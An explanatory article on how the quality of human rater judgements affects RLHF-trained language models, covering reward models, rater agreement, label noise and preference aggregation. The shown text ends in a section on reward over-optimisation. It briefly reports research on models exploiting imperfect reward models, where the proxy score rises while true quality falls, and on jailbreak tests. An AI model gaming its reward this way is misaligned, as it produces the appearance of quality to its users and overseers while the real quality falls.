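# How the quality of human feedback shapes the behaviour of AI language models

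## How human judgements are used to train language models

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Developers train it by having it predict the next word across an enormous amount of writing and adjusting it after each prediction. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it isn't yet an assistant. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions in the same style, since web pages contain both.

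Post-training is everything developers do to turn a model that predicts text into one that answers people, and a good part of it relies on human judgements. Companies pay people to write sample answers and, much more often, to say which of two answers is better. These people are raters, also called annotators, labellers or evaluators. Some are crowd raters, whom companies recruit in large numbers without requiring any training in the subject. Others are expert raters, such as a published novelist who judges fiction. Developers train a second program to predict the raters' verdicts, then train the language model to score well with that program. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The finished assistant can pick up the raters' biases, such as a preference for long answers.

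### The stages of training

After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it on written demonstrations. A rater gets a prompt, which is a question or instruction, and writes the answer an assistant should give. The model then learns to predict those answers the same way it learned to predict web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts, as the first step in turning GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Meta's team, in *Llama 2* (2023), stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. They had set aside millions of ready-made examples in favour of a smaller, cleaner set, and the model improved. They then compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good, so they concluded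 that raters' time was better spent comparing answers than writing them.

Training a model to imitate human demonstrations has limits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that word-by-word training does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless synonym, and that it teaches the model to copy bad demonstrations as well as good ones. It is also easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. So the next stage is the preference comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the one they prefer.

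The idea of training on human judgements came from work on robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train programs on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 such answers, which the researchers themselves gave in under an hour.

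*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, with mixed results. The raters liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) supervised their raters much more closely. Raters preferred the summaries of Reddit posts written by their model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times the size, trained only on demonstrations, scored 43%. Some of that lead came from the new summaries being longer, and correcting for length took about five points off. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

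Human raters are too slow and too expensive to grade every answer a language model writes during training. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, a reward model, rather than people, graded 256,000 attempts at answering prompts. A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output a single number for a prompt and an answer, instead of a next word. They fit it to the raters' comparisons, and it can then score any answer, including answers nobody has seen. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers slightly more likely and the low-scoring ones slightly less likely.

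### One comparison, from the rater's screen to the changed model

A comparison published by Stiennon and colleagues is useful for tracing the whole process, because the raters disagreed about it. The prompt is a Reddit post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and her bridal party is hard to get together. Summary A mentions doubts about whether to try on dresses and whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B describes her turning into a "blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law. B is accurate but leaves out most of the story. A covers more, but she never says in the post that she doubts whether to try on dresses.

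A rater first saw the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which helps to expose vague wording. Then the rater read the post and marked a nine-point scale, from confidence that A was better to confidence that B was. Four raters chose A and three chose B. (The researchers picked this pair because it was hard. Most pairs went to a single rater.)

To turn votes into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

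P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. Four votes out of seven for A is 57%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.29 in A's favour.

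The reward model has to find such scores by trial and error. It scores both answers in a comparison, and training pushes down a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser))) )

The reward model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, averaged over all the comparisons. If the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. For a pair on which raters split four to three, the average loss is lowest when the majority's choice scores about 0.29 points higher.

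The formula assumes that a single number can capture how good an answer is. It therefore has to weigh accuracy against coverage on one scale, and it cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, Lambert adds that real preferences change over time and depend on how someone frames the question. In the wedding case, the reward model would record a slight lead for A but not why the raters split.

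Now the language model itself changes. Training it simply to get the highest score would be a mistake, because the reward model is only reliable on the sort of answers that raters have compared. So developers charge a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the one that learned from demonstrations. In the version that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, training maximises the average of

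r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt and y an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the new model writes that answer, π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of writing it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The logarithm, averaged over the new model's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Too small a penalty can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

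The best possible model under this objective has an exact form:

new probability = original probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. An answer that the starting model would never write stays impossible, however high its score, because zero times anything is zero. Among the answers it might write, small differences in score can become very large differences in probability. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either wedding summary, and the reward model learned the raters' split exactly. Stiennon and colleagues set β at 0.05. Dividing the gap in score by 0.05 gives about 5.75, and exp(5.75) is about 315, so the raters' four-to-three split becomes a preference of 315 to 1. With β at 1, it would have stayed at four to three. A real training run stops after a fixed number of steps and may end far from this optimum,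 but it still pushes the model towards almost always giving the answer that a narrow majority of raters preferred.

Developers can skip or simplify some of these stages. Because the formula ties scores to probabilities, Rafailov and colleagues could rearrange it and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Meta used this method, direct preference optimisation, for the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Developers can also keep the reward model and simplify the last stage. For the early versions in *Llama 2*, the team sampled many answers to each prompt and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest score.

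### Other ways to record a judgement

Developers can also ask raters for a rating, which is a score for one answer by itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes an early attempt with a scale of 1 to 10. Good raters often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing output. Comparisons avoid most of these problems, and ratings are now used mainly as side information. InstructGPT's raters gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt, and only the rankings were used to train the reward model. Ranking also produces many comparisons at once, with six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine.

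Raters can also record how strongly they prefer one answer to another. The raters for *Llama 2* marked each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and the team adjusted the loss so that stronger preferences required a wider gap between the two answers' scores. Weak preferences were hard to learn from. On held-out comparisons about helpfulness, the reward model picked the rater's choice 81% of the time when the rater had called it significantly better, and 55% of the time, slightly better than chance, when the difference was negligible. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs whose answers were too similar.

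Editing takes more work from the rater, who rewrites the answer. The new version can then serve as a demonstration or as the preferred answer in a pair with the old one. Raters can also write criticism in plain words or mark particular passages as good or bad. Lambert says these richer signals are harder to collect and little used in practice. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a program can use to grade an answer point by point.

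The cheapest judgements come from users, who click a thumb up or down under an answer. Each click gives only one bit of information, but it comes from someone who had a real reason to ask. Some products show two answers and ask which is better. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert reproduces two nearly identical answers that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between. Depending on the product, a company may train on these clicks or only use them to compare its models.

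### How laboratories choose raters and buy their judgements

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To choose them, the researchers labelled a set of texts as sensitive (toxic, sexual, political and so on) or not, ranked a set of answers by quality, and checked how often each candidate agreed with them on each task. They also marked each candidate's written answers to sensitive prompts out of 7, and asked candidates to list the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and 6 out of 7 on the written answers.

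OpenAI chose raters largely for their agreement with its researchers. Raters didn't need professional training in writing, although 46% of the customer prompts fell under "generation", which covers things like stories, adverts and emails. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, about nine in ten had a university degree and about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits the model to the preferences of this group and the researchers, not to human values in general. The instructions also shaped the result. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

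After choosing raters, developers also need to calibrate them, which means bringing their judgements into line with what the developers want. Stiennon and colleagues began with a paid training round in which raters were told, immediately after some comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could spot disagreements and discuss them, sometimes by video call. They paid raters by the hour and fired the weakest performers.

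Larger purchases go through vendors. According to Lambert, the laboratory and the vendor first agree on a long instruction document full of corner cases. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the laboratory expects to discard more of the data from these batches than from later ones because the quality is not yet good enough. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. This is one buyer's experience, and bigger contracts can look quite different. *Llama 2* reports that the choice of vendor can markedly affect the finished model.

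As the language model improves, its answers stop resembling those the reward model learned from, and the reward model becomes less accurate. Meta therefore collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, with new ones on the latest version before each round of training. In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

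Nearly all of this detail comes from papers published between 2017 and 2024. Current practice at the leading laboratories is mostly private. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders also don't know how the laboratories divide the work between people and model graders (language models that judge outputs in place of a person). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes one such mixture, in which language models label comparisons using nearly the same guidelines as the human raters and up to eight labelled examples. Lambert's impression is that paid human work outside preference data now goes mainly into writing prompts and tasks at the edge of what models can do.

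Even the instructions to raters are hard to find. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT and later deleted them, and Lambert recovered the copy now online. Some companies publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. But outsiders cannot compare these documents with the raters' instructions, or check how closely the trained model reflects the raters' choices.

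## What makes a human judgement good: reliability and validity

Developers choose and keep raters largely by checking whether they agree with the researchers or with one another. Agreement is a sign of reliability, which is how consistent judgements are between raters or when one rater judges the same thing twice. Validity is how well a judgement measures the quality the developer wanted to measure.

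Suppose ten raters compare 100 pairs of answers to find the more accurate one in each, and they always pick the longer answer. They agree perfectly, but they may have measured only length, and adding raters with the same habit would not help. Now suppose eleven other raters judge accuracy, but the questions are hard and each rater gets only 65% of the pairs right. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree on about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The majority of the eleven is still right about 85% of the time, so combining individually unreliable judgements can give a good measure of accuracy.

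Checking validity requires evidence other than the ratings themselves. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) proposes comparing the word counts of summaries with their ratings, to see whether raters wrongly favour longer texts. A correlation wouldn't prove that they do, since longer summaries may also contain more of the important information.

Stiennon and colleagues ran into this problem with summaries of news articles. On a seven-point scale, their raters gave an average of 6.23 to the first three sentences of the article and only 5.54 to the human-written reference summary. The extracts were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher after adjusting for length, at 5.68. The researchers then read 143 of the judgements and found 20 in which a rater had preferred the extract by three points or more. In 13 of these, the reference summary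 left out a key point, often because its writer expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The raters' preference had seemed strange but was largely reasonable, which the researchers could not have learned from an agreement rate.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Here two raters have judged the same 100 pairs:

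| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Each picks A 60% of the time. If they chose independently at that rate, they would both pick A on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both pick B on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.52.

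kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

The raters have covered a little over a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

Raw percentages are most misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the same two people mark 100 answers as harmful or harmless, and each calls 90 of them harmless. They agree on 82 harmless answers but on only 2 of the 10 that each calls harmful, so their raw agreement is 84%. Chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.11.

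For judgements on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

### Published agreement rates

Published figures come from quite different exercises. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, in which three to five raters compared most pairs of answers. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs from the preference data that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2022. Two people labelled each pair.

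| Source | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Pick the best of several summaries | Rater and researcher make the same choice | 38% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pick the better of two summaries | Same choice, ties left out | 72% between raters, 73% between researchers, 77% between rater and researcher |
| Wang and colleagues | Compare two answers on a six-step scale with no tie | Weighted kappa | 0.49 before filtering, 0.88 after |
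| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Pick A, B or neither | Same choice | 59% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | The same labels | Same choice, or either rater has no preference | 81% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | The same labels | Weighted kappa | 0.40 |

The datasets can't be fairly ranked by the last column, because its figures depend on how agreement is counted and how many options raters choose from. Dsouza and Kovatchev's labels look poor or rather good depending on whether "no preference" counts as agreeing with everybody. The 38% in the top row is less poor than it looks beside 77%, because a rater who guesses among several summaries will match the researcher less than half the time.

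Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also persuade a doubtful colleague, so the 95% figure does not measure agreement between independent judgements.

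Filtering can change the agreement figure more than anything else. Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar votes on each pair, then dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be reduced to −1, 2 and 3, and the pair dropped because those votes span four points. This raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.84. They also removed the 22% of pairs whose votes averaged about zero, which raised it to 0.88. Much of the rise is automatic, because the procedure removes disagreement before agreement is measured. The filtering may still be sensible for training, but 0.88 applies only to the labels that were kept and is a poor guide to how well the raters agreed.

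More agreement is not always better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that maximising agreement can leave comparisons that teach a model only superficial things. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least did not make their reward model more accurate. Asking more people about the same pair did improve the labels, as a majority of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater. They still usually collected only one judgement per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

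Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared each rater's judgements across two formats. The student raters scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers in pairs. A student's scores matched their choice on only 60% of pairs (88% if a tie counts as a match). Raters mostly disagreed with each other on different pairs in the two formats. The format seems to have mattered more than whether a particular answer was hard to judge.

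### Opinions that exist only because someone asked

One explanation is that some raters had no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's votes. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change the pattern of answers.

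One of the four kinds of rating that Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion. Researchers detect non-attitudes by giving the same rater the same item again later. The paper's examples come from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. One participant scored an ordinary greeting, sent in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A real opinion about the greeting is unlikely to produce all three scores.

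A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The test is whether the rater's answer changes when the item is reworded but its substance stays the same. Psychologists have found, for example, that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than about 10% mortality. In other experiments, people chose A over B but gave B the higher score, and Dsouza and Kovatchev saw something similar in their students. A constructed preference still carries some information about what the rater cares about, but it may not hold in another context.

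Measurement artefacts come from how a question is asked or from confusion about the task. One PRISM participant gave a reply that merely repeated the prompt a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. Researchers can catch such cases by including obviously bad answers, and can look for order effects by swapping the positions of two answers. In a study by Wang and colleagues, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to the order or to stronger models having written more of the second answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev had a better check because their students also marked each answer alone. The students favoured the first answer in pairs, 43% to 37%, but also gave it higher marks when they saw it alone, so order probably wasn't the reason.

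The last kind is a genuine preference. It stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded, fits the person's related opinions and predicts what the person does. Even here, the developer may be measuring the wrong thing. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both can apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues say that repeating questions cannot reveal such differences. Researchers have to interview raters or test statistically whether different groups interpret the same item differently.

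### What turned up in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person's scores for the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that 57% of PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also rests on the researchers' judgement. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. The link they report between type of content and type of inconsistency is therefore partly circular. They matched the prompt and the reply, but the surrounding conversation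 could still differ, and "You're welcome" may deserve a better score after good advice than after bad advice.

The other dataset Ghafouri and colleagues used, *PluriHarms*, was built to study disagreement. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written the prompts at eleven levels of harm, and the researchers picked many from the middle levels. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that were close in meaning and found three pairs that they considered equivalent. Of 281 comparisons between a rater's two scores for a pair, 16.7% showed a gap of more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

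Between two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. The individual changes cancelled out, as random error does when researchers pool enough judgements. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Pooling would not remove this difference, because the wording pushed many raters in the same direction. They may also have noticed a real difference between the requests. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and there were only three pairs.

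In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse than the other. Raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower in 7.9% of those comparisons.

### The 18.6% figure

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. For this, Ghafouri and colleagues used a broader measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores:

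inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They split the raters at the median and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above or below 50.

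According to an appendix, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did, compared with a vote drawn from all raters. Of the 150 prompts, 17 is about 11% and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons, though the paper doesn't state the denominator. Li and colleagues also aimed to draw 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift in opinion can move a prompt across the cutoff. A more typical dataset would probably show fewer flips.

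A more serious problem with the ratio itself is that it treats varied ratings within a theme as inconsistency, even though prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 5 to a harmless question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one is scored as inconsistent for telling them apart. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm is scored as consistent and also has a higher average, which could explain at least part of the link between consistency and severity. The ratio may therefore be a reliable measure of something other than whether people have real preferences.

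Li and colleagues instead interpret disagreement in the same data as a sign of legitimate differences between people. Raters with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, although Li and colleagues note that most of the variation was bound to come from differences between prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits did not usefully predict who was inconsistent, so a developer could not screen out inconsistent raters by background.

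### Weak preferences and other objections

An inconsistent rater may still have a real preference. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts prefers A, though not strongly, and the Bradley-Terry formula can represent this as a gap of 1.1 between the two answers' scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible, but reply that the same inconsistency can come from a person with no preference, or from features that a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers. A model of random choice does not distinguish between these cases.

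People without preferences do limited damage if they choose at random. If half the raters pick A 75% of the time and the other half toss a coin, A still wins 62.5% of the votes, although its lead in log-odds shrinks from 1.1 to 0.5. Variation that follows wording or order is a much more serious problem, because collecting more votes can make a developer more confident in the wrong result. People without an opinion may also fall back on a shared shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, and then their votes don't cancel out.

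Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that the raters were inattentive, because PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks and the rest handled the clear-cut prompts sensibly. This makes constant carelessness unlikely, but a person can pass every check and still misread one question about a reactor. Ghafouri and colleagues also address the objection that models trained on human feedback work well. They suggest that the faults may be harmless in ordinary use, or that the people who evaluate the models may make the same mistakes as the people who trained them.

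They leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Measuring how often raters contradict themselves would be fairly cheap. In their example, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job adds $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their earlier answer. They would also let raters say they are unsure. Wang and colleagues instead gave raters no option to call two valid answers equal, hoping this would make them look harder for small differences. Some raters may well have looked harder, but a forced choice doesn't show whether a rater found a difference or just picked an answer.

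## How different rating errors change what a model learns

Pooling enough judgements cancels out random error, such as misclicks and guesses, but not systematic error from habits many raters share, such as trusting a confident tone. Raters can also disagree without anybody making a mistake, because they want different things from an answer. A typical preference dataset doesn't record which of these happened.

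### Careless raters and biased raters

Suppose answer A is sounder and answer B is showier, and attentive raters choose A a share p of the time. Now flip a share e of the labels at random. A vote for A can enter the dataset in two ways: a rater chose A and the label stayed as it was, or a rater chose B and the label flipped. Adding these gives

recorded preference for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

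Subtracting one half from each side gives A's lead over an even split:

recorded preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

When raters prefer response A to response B, but each rating has a probability e of being flipped at random, A's average lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e. A stays ahead as long as e is below one half. At one half the lead disappears, and above that B looks better.

Suppose 40% of raters are attentive and choose A 80% of the time, while the other 60% click at random. Half of the random clicks match the answer the rater would have chosen with more care, so e is 30%, and A wins 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 62% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about +0.49, so the reward model still scores A higher.

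Now suppose the same 60% skim the answers and choose B, the showier one, 80% of the time. A wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of the votes, and the gap is about −0.24. Reinforcement learning then magnifies this gap. With β at 0.1, a language model that was equally likely to write either answer favours B at the optimum by exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11 to 1.

| Pool of raters | Votes for A | Learned gap | Odds after training, β = 0.1 |
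|---|---|---|---|
| All attentive | 80% | +1.39 | about 1,000,000 to 1 for A |
| 40% attentive, 60% clicking at random | 62% | +0.49 | about 134 to 1 for A |
| 40% attentive, 60% skimming | 44% | −0.24 | about 11 to 1 for B |

More votes help only in the pool with random clickers, where A wins a majority more than 99% of the time with 101 votes. In the pool with skimmers, A wins about 11% of the time with 101 votes and less than once in 10,000 with 1,001. Slightly less biased skimmers would also tip the result to B, provided they made up 60% of the pool and chose B more than 70% of the time.

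Random clicking still does harm. A developer needs roughly nine times as many votes to be as sure that A is ahead as with attentive raters alone. Random clicking also obscures how much worse one answer is than another. If attentive raters reject an answer 99% of the time, the reward gap should be 4.6, more than three times the gap for an answer they reject 80% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, the gaps shrink to 0.83 and 0.49. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but it scores a disastrous answer only a little below a mediocre one, which matters when training has to trade one quality against another.

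The formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more errors, a pattern they call instance-dependent noise. An average error rate can then be misleading. Suppose raters get 10% of labels wrong on nine tenths of the pairs, but 70% wrong on the remaining tenth, where the worse answer contains a convincing falsehood. The overall error rate is only 16%, but on the difficult pairs a true preference of 80% for the accurate answer is recorded as 38%, so the reward model learns to prefer the answer with the falsehood.

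### When raters want different things

Disagreement between raters can distort a reward model even if they are all careful. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which it defines as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. This might be the rater's income, the instructions they received or the day of the week.

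A reward model trained on pooled comparisons provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The Borda count can pick an answer that few people want most. Imagine that someone asks for comments on their first short story, and the model can offer blunt criticism (A), warm encouragement (B) or a polite mixture (C). Raters fall into three camps:

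| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Criticism | Mixture | Encouragement |
| 38% | Encouragement | Mixture | Criticism |
| 10% | Mixture | Encouragement | Criticism |

Criticism wins 52% of the votes against each of the other two, so its Borda count is 0.52. The mixture wins 48% against criticism and 62% against encouragement, for an average of 0.55. Encouragement gets 0.43. The reward model therefore gives its highest score to the polite mixture, even though only a tenth of the raters wanted it most and it would lose a direct vote against criticism.

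Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda voting also rewards tactical lying. In this example, if some supporters of criticism, amounting to 10% of all raters, falsely voted for encouragement over the mixture, the mixture's score would fall to 0.50 and criticism would win. If too many supporters of criticism did this, encouragement would win instead.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If 80% of users each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain ten, mentioning it produces an average gain of 1.2 points, even though four out of five users prefer answers that leave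 it out.

A model can still learn to rank answers correctly by average benefit if the hidden differences behave like random error, with the same spread for every answer and no connection between one answer and another. Otherwise, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, any method that uses only comparisons will get the ranking wrong for some preferences, even with unlimited comparisons. A developer then needs other information, such as who the raters are or how strongly they feel.

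Their experiment used HH-RLHF, the preference data that Anthropic released in 2022. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, and the one trained on harmlessness did so for 4%. The figure for the combined model was 25%, even though the raters had followed their instructions. Training on harmlessness data alone did not solve the problem, because that model scored the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts higher only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

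Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. Judging answers by the low end of their range reduced the harmful choices to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This method works when caution is the right response to disagreement. A wide range doesn't show whether the raters had different values or one group was wrong.

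*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a different remedy on simulated robots. Its reward model has four scoring components that can specialise in different ways of judging a movement. It achieved the best average in each of three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task. But the components are weighted according to the movement, not who is judging it, and the model still outputs a single score.

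### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

A reward model can mislead training even if every label is correct, because it has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this on models from the GPT-3 family. Having people judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

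The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is kept. The proxy score generally kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell.

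Two formulas fitted the gold score, R, well. Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting model:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

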